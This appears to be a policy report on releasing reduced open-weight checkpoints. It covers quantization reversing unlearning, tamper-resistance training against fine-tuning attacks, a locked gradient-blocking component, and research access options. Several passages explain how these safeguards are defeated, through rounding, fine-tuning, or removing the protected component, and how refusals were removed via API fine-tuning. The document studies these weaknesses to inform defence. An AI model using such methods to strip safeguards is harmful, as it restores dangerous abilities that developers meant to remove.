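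The researchers gave one Harry Potter model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the book. The model scored 99.8 before unlearning and 13.0 afterwards. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 8 bits left the score at 12.4, but rounding them to 4 bits raised it to 75.6. The original model scored 85.3 at 4 bits, so the unlearned one had recovered nearly all that a 4-bit copy could be expected to reproduce. GPTQ and AWQ, which are more elaborate 4-bit methods, gave similar results on the news articles.

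Rounding can undo unlearning because developers make only very small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Take the weight of 0.31 from the earlier rounding example and suppose that unlearning lowers it to 0.308. With a 4-bit scale of 0.1, both values are stored as 3 and restored as 0.3. If most of the changes are lost this way, the rounded unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded original. An 8-bit scale is 16 times finer, at 0.00625. It stores 0.31 as 50 and 0.308 as 49, so the effect of unlearning survives.

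This result counts against combining the proposal's two kinds of lesser checkpoint. A cautious developer might make its model unlearn a dangerous subject and then publish only a 4-bit copy, expecting each measure to add protection. If the unlearning changed the weights only slightly, rounding them would undo much of its effect without any attack. The developer would miss this if it ran its safety tests before rounding. Publishing the unlearned model at full precision doesn't avoid the problem, because volunteers routinely make 4-bit copies to save memory and could restore the knowledge by accident. By the definition above, such a checkpoint has almost no durability, since restoring the ability takes no hazardous data or training.

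Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the recovery by making larger changes only to the parts of the model most closely connected with the text to be forgotten. In a second version of the Harry Potter experiment, this cut the 4-bit model's recall score from 75.6 to 16.4, but its score on related knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With a different unlearning method, the model's truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before rounding. The results also depended heavily on the settings. Developers can make unlearning survive rounding, but so far only by risking much of the model's usefulness.

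These experiments mostly concern copyrighted text, and a developer that used another method to make a model unlearn hazardous biology might see less of that knowledge return. Filtering the training data should be safer in this respect, because a model never trained on the material has no such knowledge for rounding to restore.

### Training against simulated attackers

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed to make removal last. They start with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. At each stage of further training, they simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a number of steps, measure how much hazardous knowledge the attacker recovers, and adjust the starting weights so that the next attack will recover less. If *θ* stands for the weights, the training minimises

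*λ*₁ × (average of *L*_TR(attack(*θ*)) over the simulated attacks) + *λ*₂ × *L*_retain(*θ*).

The first term penalises model weights from which an attack succeeds, and the second penalises damage to ordinary abilities. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the relative importance of the two terms.

How the researchers measured an attack's success greatly affected how well the training worked. They first trained the model to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. The model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. Training the model to spread its probabilities evenly over the possible next words worked better, and the simulated attacker then made little progress at any point.

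Tamirisa and colleagues tested the finished models on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which they had not used in training. They reported that TAR resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps and lasted far longer than 12 other safeguards with similar scores on MMLU.

Others who tested TAR were much less impressed. The best-known re-evaluation is *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which Qi, Wei and colleagues published in December 2024. O'Brien and colleagues report that both this study and one by Che and colleagues found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made models write badly and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien's group left TAR out of their own comparison partly because of these findings and partly because it needs a lot of computing and is hard to get right.

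The results from Che and colleagues are more favourable to TAR on resistance than this summary suggests. Even the most effective attack raised the model's hazardous score by only 8 points, to 36 per cent. But the model's conversation score had dropped from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, and its writing often lacked fluency. Making a model resist retraining is easy if the model doesn't have to work. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves note that overwriting the weights with random noise would be enough.

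The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. In their work on weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to measure the abilities that TAR preserved. In the later test, TAR's MMLU score fell only from 64 to 54, so a developer relying on MMLU could have missed the collapse in the model's writing.

This approach also has a general weakness, which is that the developer has to choose the simulated attacks before release, while a real attacker can study the published weights and try something else. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) indicate that the problem persists. The second argues that such defences wear away as an attacker continues training. The UK AI Security Institute judged in 2025 that people could undo the available methods in minutes with dozens of examples.

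### Keeping part of the model locked

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose that the developer publish most of the weights for anyone to retrain but protect a small component from alteration. They call this a partially protected open-weight release.

The component sits after the model's last main layer and interferes with training on harmful examples. During training, the software compares the model's output with the desired answer and sends a correction, the gradient, back through the layers to show how each weight should change. The component is supposed to let predictions through as usual but stop the gradient when an example is harmful, so that the earlier layers learn nothing from that example.

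If *h* is the list of numbers that represents a token at that point in the model, the component computes

*O*(*h*) = (*h* *W* *h*ᵀ) × *h*,

where *W* is a fixed matrix and *h*ᵀ is *h* written as a column. The part in brackets is a single number, so the output is just a rescaled copy of *h*, and a second piece, the inverse adapter, removes the scaling. The developer chooses *W* so that *hW* is close to zero for known harmful examples. Every term of the gradient contains *hW* or a close equivalent, so the gradient also comes close to zero. For example, if harmful text gave *h* = (1, 0) and *W* kept only the second number in each list, *hW* would be (0, 0). Harmless text with *h* = (0.6, 0.8) would give (0, 0.8), and training could continue.

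Real examples do not separate so neatly, so the developer sets a threshold for how small *hW* must be before the component blocks the gradient. Huang and colleagues tested six combinations of models and datasets. With a fixed threshold, the fine-tuned models produced harmful replies about as rarely as before the attack. On the easier datasets, most harmless examples still got through. The trade-off between blocking harm and preserving useful training was clearer on BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe conversations.

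The method covers only attackers who have one graphics card and around 100 harmful examples, and who do not delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component. That is a very large exclusion for a published model. The inverse adapter leaves the whole component with almost no effect on the model's predictions, so a version without the component would work just as well but have no protection. Huang and colleagues expect developers to prevent removal by, for example, encrypting the component or entangling it with the rest of the model, which they argue would make removal require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They do not claim to have built a finished version of such a safeguard, though the durability of the release depends on it.

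Whether the release is still open-weight depends on how the developer locks the component. If "open-weight" means that anyone can download, run and alter the model, a model with a part that nobody may alter does not fully qualify. If users need a key from the developer to run an encrypted component, the developer can refuse to supply it, much as it can close an API account. If the key comes with the download, a skilled user may be able to extract it. Merely freezing the component leaves the release open in practice but gives the least protection, because the user's own training software can ignore the instruction to freeze it.

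### Which abilities can be removed

Hardening makes sense only if a developer can remove a dangerous ability without ruining the rest of the model. Thinking Machines has made this a research aim, which it calls decoupling dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, but it has not yet reported experiments of its own. Its hypothesis is that much dangerous biology depends on particular findings, such as which reagents and conditions work in a laboratory, and that a model learns these from specific documents and cannot easily deduce them. Removing the documents might therefore remove the ability.

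The company cites *Deep Ignorance* as early support but gives two reasons for doubt. A model that reasons well may reconstruct what the developer removed, and dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate cleanly from ordinary technical knowledge.

The word list used for *Deep Ignorance* illustrates the second problem. It included "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. These terms appear in research on dangerous viruses, but also in material that a doctor or vaccine researcher would want a model to know. The classifier can return some harmless documents to the training data, and the general tests showed little damage. But those tests contain few questions that only a virologist would ask, so a specialist might notice losses that don't show in the average scores.

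Filtering out a narrower topic would spare more useful knowledge, but it seems to be less durable. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works better for a whole field of science or engineering than for a niche topic within one, likely because neighbouring topics supply much of what the model needs to fill a small gap.

Filtering also does little to change a model's general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, some of the resulting models were easier to trick into harmful replies after safety tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost any human writing, rather than from precise facts in a few documents. A model may also need to have seen harmful text to recognise and avoid it.

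Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because hacking shares so much with ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read code, follow data through it and notice where the program mishandles unexpected input, and a programmer needs the same skills to fix it. A filter that removed every discussion of software flaws would also remove the warnings and repair guides that defenders use, and the model could still learn to reason about code from millions of harmless programs. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive work as an open question.

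Restoring a hacking ability may also be easier than restoring a biological one. A computer can automatically check whether an attack on a practice system worked, which it can't do for a laboratory protocol, so an attacker can generate hacking training data without an expert. OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss, but the company was trying to add to the model's existing skill, and regaining a suppressed skill could take much less training.

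Despite these difficulties, press coverage of DeepSeek's December 2026 policy reported that Alibaba and Tencent had released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. The coverage included no test scores or description of the method, and no independent test of the reduction appears to be public. "Reduced ability" could mean that the companies filtered the training data, applied unlearning or trained the models to refuse. A user who asked for an attack might see the same failure in all three cases, but the effort needed to undo the change could differ greatly.

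An independent tester could settle much of this by comparing a reduced model with an otherwise similar one that the company had not altered. Suppose the unaltered model solves 60 per cent of hacking tasks and 80 per cent of ordinary programming tasks, while the reduced model solves 20 and 78 per cent. The company would appear to have removed much of the hacking ability with little loss in ordinary programming. The tester would then fine-tune both models with the same data and budget. If the reduced model rose to 58 per cent on the hacking tasks after $100 of training, the company would have published a model with almost the full hacking ability. If it stayed near 20 per cent after $100,000, the company would have separated two skills that most researchers expect to be closely connected.

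## What research each kind of checkpoint allows

Outsiders would need both versions of the model to run that comparison, but a developer that follows the proposal publishes only one. The proposal's second premise is that the released checkpoint keeps most of the research value of the full weights. Testing this premise requires looking at what researchers do with model weights.

### How researchers use open weights

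The best count comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its analysts chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed 516 papers that named one of them in the title or abstract, starting with the most cited. In 242 of these papers, the researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. The percentages below are out of 258 because papers that used two families count twice. They add up to more than 100 because many papers fall into more than one category.

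| Use | Share of papers | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining a model's internals | 27% | To a very limited extent |
| Compression, including quantization | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining on large bodies of text | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing hardware | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

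For comparison, the analysts found 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which relied on prompting. In a separate search, they found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model through an API.

About a quarter of these papers studied compression, and publishing only a quantized copy would directly hinder that work, because a researcher with a new rounding method needs unrounded weights to start from and to compare the result with. We can't use these figures to estimate what share of all AI research needs weights, because CSET discarded papers that only prompted an open model. The figures also leave out unpublished work and overrepresent older models, whose papers have had longer to collect citations.

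### Five kinds of work compared

The next table rates how well each kind of access supports five common kinds of research. The quantized copy is a 4-bit version of the finished assistant. The API gives access to the original assistant, with fine-tuning on roughly the terms OpenAI offered in 2025.

| Research | Full-precision base model | Quantized copy | Safety-tuned copy | Hardened copy | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
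| Reading internal activations | Good: everything is visible at the original precision | Partial: visible, but details may differ from the original | Partial: visible, but tuning has altered them | Partial: hardening may have altered them further | Poor: the developer shows little beyond the output |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Good: any method and any data | Good: adapters work about as well as at 16 bits | Good: trains normally, though from an altered start | Partial: some kinds resist even harmless training | Partial: few methods and a cap on data |
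| Safety and bias evaluation | Partial: shows raw tendencies, not an assistant's behaviour | Partial: results may hold only for that file | Good: this is the version people use | Partial: a wrong answer may hide knowledge | Good: prompts are enough, if the version stays fixed |
| How abilities arise in training | Partial: shows only the end of pretraining | Poor: rounding hides small changes between stages | Poor: later training covers the earlier stages | Partial: useful beside an unhardened twin | Poor: earlier stages are unavailable |
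| Testing safeguards | Poor: it has none, but it is a baseline | Partial: tests that copy's refusals only | Good: researchers can try to retrain it | Good: they can attack the protection itself | Partial: tests filters too, but few kinds of retraining |

The quantized copy is most useful for fine-tuning, since the QLoRA experiments showed almost no loss from starting at 4 bits. It also suits laboratories with little money. *Beyond Release* estimates that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $300,000 at 16 bits and $200,000 at 8 bits. Fine-tuning all of its weights would take 3.25 terabytes of memory. But anyone with the full weights can make a quantized copy, so publishing only the copy gains poorer laboratories little and withholds the original from those that could afford to use it.

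Research on how abilities arise needs more than the full-precision base model. A single checkpoint cannot show, for instance, when in training a model learned to do arithmetic. Researchers need a series of checkpoints from training, and preferably the training text. CSET notes that none of its eight model families came with openly available pretraining data. The proposal does not address this need because it concerns only which version of the finished weights to publish.

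An API is enough for much evaluation, because tests of bias or refusals consist mostly of prompts. Researchers still depend on the developer to keep the model unchanged. CSET reports that one group testing ChatGPT's mathematics through the website could not find out which version it was using or control the randomness of the answers. Fine-tuning is more restricted. In June 2025 OpenAI let customers upload at most 512 megabytes of training data, half the limit when CSET began its study, and choose among three training methods. Customers could see a few measures of progress but nothing inside the model. Fine-tuning through the API was enough for the 2023 experiment that removed GPT-3.5's refusals, but not for finding out what had changed in the model's weights.

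### Whether findings carry over from one precision to another

Researchers who had only a 4-bit copy would want to know whether their findings about its internals also held for the original. No published study appears to test this directly by starting with the copy. Several studies have instead applied tools made for the original to a quantized version, with mixed results.

The most discouraging results concern sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that break a model's activations (the numbers passing between its layers) into thousands of "features". Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable idea, such as legal language. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) applied autoencoders trained on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to quantized copies given the same text as the originals. A feature "survived" if its activity in the copy had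 a correlation above 0.9 with its activity in the original. At 8 bits, 98 to 99 per cent of active features survived. At 6 bits, 62 per cent survived for Pythia and 51 per cent for Gemma, and at 4 bits only 15 and 12 per cent did.

The 4-bit figures probably exaggerate the problem, because Duan used a simple method, with one scale for a whole row of weights, that badly damaged the models. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 46 per cent for Gemma and 371 per cent for Pythia. Better 4-bit formats do far less harm. The results also depend on the cut-off of 0.9. Pythia's survival rate at 6 bits is 80 per cent with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44 per cent with one of 0.95. Gemma's 7-bit result is harder to dismiss, because its perplexity improved by nearly 6 per cent but 19 per cent of its features still fell below the cut-off. A copy can therefore predict text at least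 as well as the original while working somewhat differently inside.

An autoencoder can also remain useful as a whole while its individual features change. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compressed GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by pruning rather than quantization, deleting half the weights in their main layers. Autoencoders trained on the original models reconstructed the pruned models' activations almost as well as newly trained ones. That may be enough for a rough description of the activations but not for tracing a particular feature.

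Broad directions in the activations seem to withstand rounding better. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, for example to make its answers more cheerful. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) calculated such lists separately for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The 8-bit lists scored at least 0.989 against the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit lists scored between 0.945 and 0.990. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) took a steering method fitted at full precision and applied it to quantized copies. The method removed 88 to 92 per cent of toxic output, whether the researchers carried it over or refitted it on the copy.

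High similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because two estimates from the same model also differ by chance. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, worked out how much for the "refusal direction", the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If a researcher splits the prompts in half and estimates the direction from each half, the expected similarity is roughly

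1 / (1 + 4/*κ*), where *κ* = *nρ*²/*d*.

Here *n* is the number of prompts of each type, *d* is the number of values in each activation, and *ρ* is the distance between the two averages relative to the spread of the prompts. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 89 prompts of each type, 1,536 values per activation and a measured *ρ* of 61.3, *κ* is about 218 and the expected similarity is 0.982.

Varshney then compared the model's refusal direction before and after rounding. At 8 bits the similarity was 0.9999, with no detectable change. At 4 bits it was 0.965, an angle of about 15 degrees. Within the 4-bit model, directions computed from two halves of the prompts had a similarity of 0.980, so chance does not explain the gap. Varshney also criticises another group for reporting a similarity of 0.996 without the number of prompts, which readers need to judge the result.

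It is less clear how much such a turn matters. Kaya found that 4-bit rounding moved two small models' activations along the refusal direction, as he had predicted. But the activations moved similarly in tests where the models' behaviour did not change, so the movement did not explain the behaviour changes he had seen elsewhere. Cruder measures give different results for different models. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, going from 16 bits to 4 reduced the number of neurons that mattered most to the answers from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B, but increased it from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2.

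Quantization and fine-tuning can both disrupt a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations to detect, for example, a harmful request. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), Duan kept the probes fixed while changing the models they read. Across 840 tests, quantization typically lowered the probes' ranking score by less than 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while fine-tuning harmed their performance much more. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for fine-tuning that teaches refusals. A 4-bit copy with no further training may therefore be a better guide to the original model's internals than a safety-tuned checkpoint at full precision.

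A probe can lose accuracy when a model is quantized, even if its ranking score stays the same. If rounding raises all of the probe's readings equally, their order does not change, but the old cut-off is wrong. In an artificial example by Varshney, such a shift cut accuracy from 73.5 to 55.0 per cent without changing the ranking score. Resetting the cut-off recovered most of the loss, but a researcher with only the quantized copy could not check whether the original needed the same correction.

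### Why a study of refusal needs two checkpoints

Suppose a team wants to know how safety tuning teaches a model to refuse. The team measures the average activation at one layer for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, before and after tuning. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two.

| Checkpoint | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
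| Base model | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Safety-tuned model | (2, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |

With both checkpoints, the team can see that the base model already separated harmful prompts from harmless ones by 1 in the first number, and that tuning added 3 in the second. If it has only the tuned model, it sees (1, 3) and might conclude that safety tuning created the whole difference, or that the model always had it. No further measurement on that checkpoint would show how much tuning had added. Qi, Panda and colleagues needed both a base model and its tuned version to discover that safety tuning mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

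The base model is the one checkpoint that a developer relying on refusals cannot publish, because it has not been trained to refuse. Publishing it for the team would also give it to attackers, who would not need even the small amount of fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals. If the developer withholds it, the team cannot do the study on that model, even if the tuned copy is good for other purposes.

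Rounding both checkpoints to 4 bits would not resolve this. The rounded base model would still not refuse requests, and the rounding could erase some of what the team wanted to measure. If tuning had changed a weight only from 0.31 to 0.308, both values would round to the same number, as in the earlier example.

The premise is roughly right for fine-tuning on a quantized copy and for testing the behaviour and safeguards of a safety-tuned one. It is wrong for research that needs a before-and-after comparison, including much of the work on how safety training works.

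### Access without publication

A developer could instead give the full weights to selected researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends this for models that are too risky to publish but have clear scientific value. The proposal follows the example of dbGaP and UK Biobank, which release genetic and health data only to approved researchers who accept security rules. Under such a scheme, the team studying refusal could have both checkpoints.

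Meta tried something similar with LLaMA, its first widely used language model. In February 2023 it announced four sizes, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and invited researchers to apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan that let anyone get the weights without applying. Within another week, a programmer had published the first version of llama.cpp, which could run a 4-bit copy of the model on a MacBook. Meta defended its approach at the time, but in July it released Llama 2 to almost everyone.

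The leak illustrates a problem of numbers. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent with 20 recipients and about 86 per cent with 2,000. A gated release can therefore be reasonably secure for a few well-protected laboratories, but not for a whole research field. Watermarks may identify the source of a leak, but they can't retrieve the file, as Mistral found when its watermarked model leaked. Licences offer even less protection. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their terms forbade. As of December 2026, no programme appears to be lending researchers the full weights of a leading closed model under a biobank-style arrangement.

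A developer could keep the weights private but let approved users read activations, run their own training methods and query the base model through a richer API that records what they do. CSET accepts that this is possible in principle and would make closed models more useful to researchers. It says developers limit access now for commercial reasons, because detailed access could help competitors copy a model. Researchers would also still depend on a company that can change the terms mid-project, as OpenAI did with its data limit.

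Under supervised access, researchers would work on the developer's premises or in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they can experiment on the model without taking the weights away. The team studying refusal could bring its own code, run it on both checkpoints and leave with averages and charts. If staff let out no more than a gigabyte of results a day, smuggling out a 140-gigabyte model that way would take at least 140 days. Özcan and colleagues warn that such arrangements need continuing funding, monitoring and infrastructure. Supervised access can also limit independence, because the developer may choose who comes in, and other groups cannot check the results without the same permission.

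The fourth option is to publish everything later. Researchers have to wait, but they eventually get every checkpoint the developer is willing to release, including the base model. Older models can stay useful for years. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and 49 of the 258 papers in CSET's count used it, though its age also gave those papers more time to gather citations. A late release adds less risk if other developers have already published equally capable models.

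EleutherAI rejected delay as a defence against misuse. It cited OpenAI's estimate that others would need about six months at best to replicate GPT-3, and argued that society had to study the attacks that language models enable and develop countermeasures. It compared the models to Photoshop, which people learned to live with although it made faking pictures easy. This is an argument against relying on delay alone. Six months could still be valuable if defenders used the time to fix weaknesses that a new model had found.

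### The case for publishing the full weights

Supporters of full openness think all these compromises leave the wrong people in control of access. EleutherAI wanted researchers without much money to be able to do safety work on large models. It thought this was urgent because future systems might be scaled-up versions of existing ones, so studying existing models while they were still fairly harmless would prepare researchers for dangerous ones. Publishing weights lets anyone inspect them and challenge the developer's account, including critics whom a company could exclude if it granted access case by case.

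EleutherAI guessed that the worst 1 per cent of malicious actors would cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, and that these actors had enough money to build or obtain a model anyway. If so, secrecy would mostly hinder defenders. Howard's worry about concentrated power applies especially to universities, which often cannot afford to train a large model. University researchers contributed to 87 per cent of the papers in CSET's sample, although academics also publish more than companies do.

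The main reply is that much of this research does not need the most capable weights. Most of the models in CSET's study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one graphics card or a few. The team studying refusal could use a public model of that size whose developer has released both the base and the tuned version. Özcan and colleagues suggest that companies committed to openness could help people use existing open models well instead of publishing ever more powerful ones.

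Past use, however, is an imperfect guide to what researchers need. CSET looked only at open model families released by April 2024, when few very large ones were available, and researchers could not have used unpublished weights. EleutherAI also pointed out that some abilities become noticeable only in larger models, so a small model may lack the behaviour researchers want to explain. For work on such abilities, a quantized or safety-tuned copy of the large model may be an adequate substitute, but a smaller open model is not.

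Concerns about concentrated power are harder to address by releasing small models, because a company's advantage lies in its best system. Releasing a quantized or red-teamed checkpoint of that system would address them only partly. A hospital could run a 4-bit copy on its own computers and keep its patients' records private, but only the developer would have the base model and decide what the public version refuses.
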